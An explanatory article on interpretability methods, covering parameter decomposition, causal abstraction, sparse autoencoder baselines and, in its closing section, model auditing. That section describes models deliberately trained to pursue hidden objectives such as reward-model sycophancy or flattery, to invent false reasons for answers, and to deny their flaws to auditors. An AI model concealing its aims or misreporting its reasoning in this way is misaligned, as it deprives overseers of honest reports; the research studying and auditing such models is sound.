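### Does an undetectable difference matter?

The Boolean network started an online argument about what faithfulness means. One reader asked Lange and colleagues to find inputs on which the transcoder gives the wrong output, for example by using numbers other than 1 and −1. The reader thought that faithfulness is about new inputs, and that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about them.

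In one such input, a and c are 1 and b and d are −0.5, so e and g are 0.5 and i is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The 16 training inputs don't determine what the transcoder outputs here, so there is no reason to expect it to agree.

One of the researchers liked the suggestion but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement. For example, two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. Another reader suggested that a one-step transcoder could be faithful in this task. The researcher replied that it could not be, however accurate its outputs, because the real circuit has two steps.

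The disagreement narrows if predictions include the results of interventions. Repeated addition computes 3 × 12 as 12, 24, 36. If someone changes the running total from 24 to 25, the answer becomes 37. The school method adds 6 and 30, so it has no running total of 24 to change. The two methods agree on every input but differ when someone changes an intermediate value, as the Boolean network and its transcoder do when e is held at 0.

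Such differences matter when the goal is to remove a capability or to check whether the model calculates an answer or recalls it, because both tasks depend on which intermediate steps the model uses. They can be ignored if the only goal is to predict the model's answers, as long as the predictions hold on every input the model will receive.

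## Weight components that sum to the original weights

A transcoder is a separate network, so it can take different steps from the layer it replaces. Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and writes its weights as a sum of components. Removing some components changes the weights but not the layers or nonlinear functions. The researchers who developed this approach first require the decomposition to be exact, then list what else it needs.

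### Why adding up is easy

If the components only have to sum to the original weights, the whole model qualifies as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that, without further requirements, they could declare the work complete without having decomposed anything. A finer split is not necessarily better. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of describing a network neuron by neuron, which is perfectly accurate but needlessly long and made of polysemantic parts.

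Matching the weights is still stricter than matching the outputs, since two networks with the same behaviour can have different weights.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, starts from parameter-faithful components and also requires them to be minimal (few are needed on any one input), mechanistically faithful (the needed ones suffice regardless of which others are present) and simple.

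### A lookup table with a remainder

A decomposition can be parameter-faithful and minimal but unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues construct one by creating a separate component for every training input that gives the right output on that input. They then add one more component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others.

We can show this with a two-weight network that multiplies its two inputs by the weights (1, 1) and adds the results, so the input (2, 1) gives 3. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). We invent the components A = (1, 7), B = (−3, 1) and C = (0, 3), then add the remainder (3, −10) so that the total is (1, 1).

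| Input | A | B | C | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 7 | 1 | 3 | −10 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | −5 | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| (1, 1), not in training | 8 | −2 | 3 | −7 | 2 |

The components' sum gives the right answer for every input. A alone is also enough for the first training input, B for the second and C for the third. But the 7 in A and the −3 in B could have been any numbers, and on the new input no single component gives the right answer, 2. The components are a lookup table of the training data that someone could write without looking inside the network.

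Splitting the weights into (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be far more sensible, since each component handles one input coordinate. But this split needs two components for the input (2, 1), so a method that only counted components would select the lookup table.

### Removing components in any combination

An obvious test is to remove all the components that an input supposedly doesn't need and see whether the output changes. The lookup table passes. On (1, 0), removing B, C and the remainder leaves A, which gives the correct output of 1.

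It passes because B and the remainder contribute −3 and 3, which cancel. Removing B alone would raise the output to 4, and removing the remainder alone would lower it to −2. VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same whichever unneeded components one removes, wholly or partly. If two components can be removed together but not separately, both count as needed. The lookup table fails this test on its first training input. The sensible split passes because its second component contributes 0 on (1, 0), so removing it does not change the output.

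This requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together must work on both. In the lookup table, A explains (1, 0) and B explains (0, 1), but A and B together give −2 and 8. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain single inputs first, then narrow tasks such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

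### The two earlier methods

VPD grew out of two methods from 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), Braun and colleagues made every component a complete set of weights, as large as the model. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input and trained the most important ones to reproduce the model's output. This needed a lot of memory, and users had to choose the number of active components in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead uses small pieces of single weight matrices. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained predictor of which pieces can be removed, and tests the predictions by removing pieces at random. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy models.

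Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the directions of one piece that was active only on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence. They also noticed that when the data use only a small part of a model, training can build a new computation from the idle pieces instead of describing the existing one. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time, so that the pieces had to work alongside the original weights. VPD similarly replaces randomly chosen matrices.

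### How VPD finds the pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input (read) direction and an output (write) direction, as in a singular value decomposition. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. A mechanism that spans several dimensions or layers needs several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping them, but rarely used it because single pieces were usually interpretable.

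Each matrix also has a remainder:

remainder = original matrix − sum of its pieces

The remainder makes the decomposition exact, as error terms do for a local replacement model, but on every input rather than only one prompt. VPD also never counts the remainder as needed, and it penalises the remainder's size.

A second network, the causal importance function, predicts which pieces the model needs. It takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece a number g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask:

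m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value in that range, so the piece may be present, partly present or absent. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance function together to keep the model's predictions the same for all values of r, while a penalty pushes g towards 0.

The importance function has eight layers, twice as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and is much wider. If it could switch pieces on and off freely, it could do much of the computation itself by selecting the right entry from a lookup table. The masks limit this because they let the function force a piece to stay on but not force one off.

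It is impossible to test every value of r, so VPD draws some samples at random and finds others adversarially, using an optimiser that changes the masks step by step in the direction that most worsens the predictions. Random masks alone were not enough, because after training without adversarial masks, a search could still find masks that made the predictions worse than chance.

A final penalty addresses simplicity. Even a rank-one piece can combine two unrelated computations, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. Suppose each computation matters at four token positions in a batch, and never at the same ones. A merged piece is then needed eight times and two separate pieces four times each, so the penalty on g is the same either way. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty, which for each piece is roughly

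times needed × log₂(1 + times needed)

The merged piece comes to 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. The separate pieces come to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, so splitting the merged piece gives a lower total.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small, on a large collection of text called the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces and left the embedding and unembedding matrices whole. Only about 10,000 pieces were in use at the end of training, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each token position.

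The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks and without the remainders. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
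| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Dropping the remainders does little harm, so the pieces account for nearly everything the model does. Keeping only the pieces that supposedly matter does more harm, and the model then performs only as well as it did after about 12% of its training. Random masks do less damage because they leave the supposedly unneeded pieces at about half strength. Those pieces must therefore contribute something together.

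The decomposition showed little sign of turning into a lookup table. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their available features, and the larger ones often split one feature into several.

A second comparison tested whether the replacements depended on their training conditions. The researchers trained transcoders for all four MLP layers to reproduce the model's final output. Some received the original model's activations as input, and others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Each kind worked well on the type of input it was trained on and badly on the other. The best transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by only 0.18 on those activations, but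 transcoders of this kind raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained earlier transcoders' errors. They had learned to produce the right final output together without each one reproducing its own layer's output. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all conditions. The best transcoders beat VPD under their own training conditions, so choosing a method by its best score would have favoured the less faithful one.

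The four requirements don't seem to determine a single set of pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the write directions of the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. The average was 0.44 for single-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output, and 0.81 for those trained in the usual way, layer by layer. The researchers are unsure how much this matters. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one.

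### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest weight components that preserve this prediction with the rest turned off. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. They form two readable paths. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

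The six pieces are an incomplete explanation. When an adversarial search chose which of the other pieces to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the other words that the rest of the model would predict. A search that used adversarial masks from the start kept 150 pieces, and the probability was then still 0.443 under attack. This larger circuit is also incomplete, because on its own it gives "her" a probability of 1.000 and so doesn't account for the model's uncertainty.

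A second prompt shows how the choice of masks affects predictions about an intervention. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing five pieces that write the output of the second attention layer at the last position lowers this to 0.015 in the full model. The researchers also removed these five pieces from a circuit of 158 pieces they had found for this task. With everything outside the circuit turned off, the probability stayed near 1.000, which would suggest that the five pieces don't matter. With adversarial masks on the other pieces, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

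### Attention behaviours that span several heads

The query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer each contain the weights of all its heads side by side, so one piece can belong to several heads. This gives a way to study computations that a split by head would cut up. In each head, the attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = sum of (activation of query piece × interaction at that distance × activation of key piece)

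The interaction comes from the weights and depends on how far apart the tokens are.

In the second layer of the small model, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most of the others also attend more to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query piece and one key piece that are both needed almost everywhere and interact most strongly at short distances. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no clear effect.

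The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. In a third, more specialised behaviour, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there", mainly in one head and less in another. A verb sometimes attends by mistake to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

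Of the three accounts, the first has stronger evidence because of the removal experiment, while the other two rely mostly on examples and interaction strengths. Pieces span all the heads by default, so a piece with weights in several heads is only weak evidence of a shared computation. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't follow what later layers do with the information.

### Editing the weights by hand

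If a piece has a known function, editing it should change the model's output predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". In the MLP of the third layer, they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, such as a colon in an ordinary sentence. They kept the read direction of one of these pieces and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face, ":o".

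They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured unwanted changes on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text in general. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the edit near emoticons but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it caused less on both.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. The edit worked in the full model, which is good evidence that this piece detects emoticons. The edit is weaker evidence about how the model normally completes them, because the new write direction pushes the answer towards "o" whatever the other five pieces do.

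### How much robustness to require

The decomposition passes its own central test when the adversarial search is short, but fails when the search runs longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, which is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore does far more harm than replacing the model with one that guesses uniformly.

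Complete robustness may be too demanding a requirement, however. In superposition, idle computations still add a little interference to the output. Suppose 50 idle pieces each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Their effects cancel, and removing each piece with probability 1/2 typically shifts the logit by about 0.5. But an adversary can remove only the 50 that subtract, which raises the logit by 5. A strict test would then reject the decomposition or count all 100 pieces as needed, although the model hardly uses them.

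Choosing pieces that precisely would require tailoring the masks to one text, which nobody would do in practice. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, applies the same change to every text and is unlikely to line up the interference on an unrelated text by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by applying the same masks to a batch of texts. The divergences above come from masks shared by 128 texts, so interference on any single text is unlikely to explain them. The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

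They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would realistically make, on the inputs those people care about. Mechanistic faithfulness is then a matter of degree that depends on the intended use, so a decomposition could be good enough for one edit and fail under another.

### Simplicity and nonlinear steps

The requirement of simplicity is even less settled. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the frequency penalty largely by trial and error, and say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Even when an input needs only a few pieces of weight, the computation they carry out can still be long or hard to follow. Some pieces also seem to serve several functions. One of the six in the "princess" circuit responds to women's names and to text about women, but also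 in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

The pieces' contributions also add up only as far as the next nonlinear function, where the effect of one piece can depend on the others. The attribution graphs between pieces don't describe this dependence. As a first step, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often two pieces make large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs overlap little, and much of the overlap is within groups of related pieces or involves a few pieces that interact with almost all the others. The second layer has far more overlap, which they take as a possible sign that its decomposition is faulty. The measure is crude, and it doesn't show whether any of these interactions affect the model's output.

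## Intervention tests that almost any account can pass

Researchers can also start with an algorithm they already understand and ask whether a network carries it out. Under causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as an account of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the network. An alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, determines which changes correspond. If there are no limits on this map, almost any algorithm that solves the task passes the test.

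### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match (B1), does the same for the second pair (B2), and then checks whether B1 and B2 agree.

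Suppose each object is a 0 or a 1, and a small network computes

p = |x₁ − x₂|

q = |x₃ − x₄|

output = |p − q|

An output of 0 means "yes" and an output of 1 means "no". Under the proposed alignment, p is 0 when B1 is "match" and 1 when B1 is "differ", and q is 0 or 1 according to B2 in the same way.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, in which they patch an activation in the network and check whether the result matches the algorithm's prediction. For example, the base input might be (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. We run both the algorithm and the network on the base input, but copy one value from the source. In the algorithm we copy B1, so B1 is "differ" and B2 is "match", and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the network we copy p, so p is 1 and q is 0, and the output is 1, which also means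 "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

Trained networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose the network's two neurons are instead

u = 0.6p + 0.8q

v = 0.6q − 0.8p

This is a rotation of p and q, and the next layer can still compute |p − q| from u and v. The table shows the output after the swap above and after a second swap with base (0, 0, 1, 0) and source (1, 0, 0, 0). We read any output below 0.5 as "yes".

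| Copied from the source | First swap | Second swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron u | 0.12 (yes) | 0.96 (no) |
| Neuron v | 1.12 (no) | 0.96 (no) |
| p, after undoing the rotation | 1 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| Algorithm's answer | no | yes |

Neither neuron alone behaves like B1. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and then rotate again, the network's output matches the algorithm's both times.

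Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns it. The method starts with some rotation, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, compares the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's weights fixed. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier work on a network trained for the pairs task found no sets of neurons that lined up with B1 and B2, but it did find a learned rotation of a hidden layer that lined up with them.

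### With an unrestricted map, every network matches

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any invertible function, not only a rotation. Such a map turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers without losing information. As before, one assigns some of the numbers to each variable, swaps them, and converts the result back into activations. They prove that a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy then exists for any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

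- The possible inputs can be put in a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
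- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. The researchers prove, for example, that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers if one ignores rounding.

The proof relies on our freedom in choosing the map. We can list the inputs, so we can also number the activation vectors that a layer can produce. We can then choose a map to new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole vector by itself. In the pairs task, the coordinate assigned to B1 might be 17 for some input, and a lookup table records that the first pair differs for number 17.

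Suppose we now copy this coordinate into a run whose own number is 42. No ordinary run has 17 in this coordinate and 42 in all the others, so we can choose which activations the map assigns to that combination. The algorithm specifies the answer when B1 comes from input 17 and B2 from input 42, and we choose an unused activation vector from which the rest of the network produces that answer. There are always enough unused vectors, because each answer has a continuum of them and the swaps require only countably many.

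The map therefore computes the algorithm's answer for every swap, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and it resembles the lookup table of weight components.

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the related argument that, under a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that philosophers presumed stricter requirements, such as matching causes and effects, would block this conclusion. The theorem shows that matching the effects of interchange interventions is not enough to block it if any map is allowed.

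### Perfect scores for untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps, using neural networks that can be run backwards. In their first test, on a small network for the pairs task, these maps matched the algorithm nearly perfectly in all three layers. Rotations matched it well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which on its own might suggest that the variables had disappeared by then. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights.

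One algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small for it, so a map that the theorem allows can still be hard to learn.

They then tested language models on the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones learned the task. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was perfect for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two small models, which the researchers think may be because late training made their activations harder for the map to use.

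These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has learned no algorithm, so its perfect score must come from the map. The researchers trained each map on a million swaps, enough for it to learn to recognise the order of the names and produce activations that lead to the right name.

### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, makes a high score more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model could do the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also learn part of the task.

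Linear maps can also miss variables that a network stores in another way. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its length to store where in the sequence it occurred. They knew of no such case in a pretrained language model. A test that assumes linear storage cannot establish that storage is linear, so the restriction to linear maps needs independent support, such as a theory of how networks encode information.

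They give the example of a circuit for the pairs task that computes B1 and, separately, the final answer directly from all four objects, but never computes B2. The second pair matches exactly when B1 and the final answer agree, so an invertible translation turns this circuit into the three-step algorithm. Under the translation, setting B1 in the algorithm means fixing B1 in the circuit and also replacing the function that computes the final answer. If a permissive map is allowed to include this replacement as an ordinary intervention, the circuit passes as an implementation of the algorithm even though it skips the B2 step.

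Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which maps to allow. They connect the question to what it takes for part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The coordinates in the theorem easily meet the first condition because each one identifies the whole input, so meeting it is little evidence here of what the network uses.

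Another reply is to require the match to hold on new inputs. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence in the study that some version of the test can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. It also shows that the choice of new inputs matters, because new sentences with familiar names were not different enough.

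### 45,702 accounts of a six-neuron network

Even with simple maps, many accounts can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

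They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a and not b, or b and not a". For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

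The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median circuit interpretations | Median perfect alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of alignments and circuit interpretations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

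XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the added noise, so the tests could rule out little. The circuit test is also weak because it checks only the output. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible accounts, although a network could contain two working copies, much as GPT-2 has backup heads. Still, the alignments passed every swap, as causal abstraction requires, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one account.

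One could accept any account of a network that lets us predict and control its behaviour, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. But two accounts that make the same predictions for one set of swaps may make different predictions for another intervention, such as removing a particular neuron. If they do, the swaps were too narrow a test. Adversarial ablation, as used for weight components, is one way to widen it.

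### Activating a dormant pathway

Learned directions can pass an intervention test in a misleading way even without a nonlinear map. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that has three hidden neurons. Here is a version with specific weights:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs x, which reaches the output only through h₃. h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is always 0.

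Suppose x is 1 in the base run and 3 in the source run. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. But if we patch the direction halfway between them, the difference of 2 in h₁ raises both h₁ and h₂ by 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the source run. The patch produces this match by switching on a neuron that the network never uses, but someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x along that direction.

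Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, in this case h₁, and patching again. If the patching effect remains, that is evidence against an illusion, but here it disappears. They also suggest checking whether the part that affects the output varies much in ordinary runs.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied to this finding in 2024 that the illusions may be artefacts of how one evaluates the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues write that Wu and colleagues defended such directions partly because people can still use them to predict and control the model. The toy network fits both positions, since the direction controls the output but isn't how the network computes it.

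*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how such directions arise. It addresses why patching a learned direction often changes a model's answer more than patching the whole activation vector does. It proves that when a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole.

Because the toy network is linear, the effects of the parts add up exactly to the effect of the whole vector. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the output by 2, the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane changes it by −2, and h₃ changes it by 2, for a total of 2. If the weight on h₂ were 4 instead of 2, the first two effects would be 4 and −4. The first direction would then have twice the effect of the whole vector, although the network would still output x for every input. A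 part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the remaining parts is in the opposite direction.

The usual training objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on movie reviews in a small Qwen model, using the last activation vector before the output. Patching that whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, but patching the learned direction had three times that effect. Across six small models, the learned direction had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of the whole vector. In fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole vector removed most of the excess. They conclude that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence for a direction, and they use whole-vector patching as the reference because it involves no training.

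### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders can similarly score well without finding the features a model uses. An autoencoder's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

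For real models, where nobody knows the true features, they trained autoencoders with parts fixed at random values. The table shows results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, with 0.5 as chance. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

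| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate such results when they say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained version on all three. In statistical tests across several layers and models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The directions kept "near" their random values could still turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers limited the turn to about 18 degrees, the three scores fell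 to 0.69, 0.64 and 0.68.

The margins are small, however, so a good score should be compared with the score for random directions as well as with chance. A probing score of 0.72 is well above chance but only slightly above the 0.69 that random directions achieve. Automatic descriptions of features were almost as accurate for near-random directions (0.88) as for trained ones (0.90). In a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so that test could barely separate them.

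A useful baseline randomises the part researchers claim to have discovered and keeps everything else the same, including the procedure for selecting features. Replacing the learned directions with random ones tests whether those directions matter, and replacing the encoder with a random one tests whether it matters when each feature is active. The probing test picks the best of 73,728 features, some of which will fit a concept by chance, and the editing test trains a mask to choose which features to change. Comparing either result only with chance performance would credit the learned features with what the selection achieved.

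## What has helped people audit models

An auditor examines a model for flaws or hidden aims, often without knowing what to look for. A decomposition could help the auditor find a flaw that nobody had listed, or predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Auditors would also like to use it as evidence that a model lacks something, such as a hidden aim.

The absence of a flaw is the hardest of these to establish. An auditor can show that a flaw exists by finding a part that carries it and confirming this by intervening, but ruling out a flaw requires accounting for the whole model, including the parts that nobody can interpret. In the attribution graph for "telephone", 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms, so a search through the graph's features would miss that influence. Interactions cause a similar problem, because an auditor who ablated GPT-2's heads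 one at a time could wrongly conclude that it has no backup name movers.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar looked for a hidden computation in the reconstruction errors of cross-layer transcoders. They trained a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. They applied transcoders trained on the original model and measured where these failed to reconstruct the new model's activations. The new errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, so the error terms did contain traces of what training had added. But only about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints, and the transcoders could not distinguish that part from harmless changes in format. A growing error term can therefore show an auditor that a model has changed, but not whether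 the change is dangerous.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers usually test auditing tools on "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. In an auditing game, the auditors don't know what the flaw is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential one in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

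*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) says the teams identified the objective by inspecting the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but SAEs were one of several techniques they used. The successful teams also had the training data, while the fourth team could only query the model. The game is good evidence that more access helps, but it can't show how much the SAEs added to a search of the data. It is also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again.

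### Fifty-six models that deny their flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the same audit many times with different tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, some models learned from conversations that demonstrated it and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, some using only examples of good evasions and others using KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

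The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
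| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a text outside the chat format, and in prefilling, it has to begin its answer with chosen words. None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. They also did much better when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, so a large part of the gain came from the variety of the prompts.

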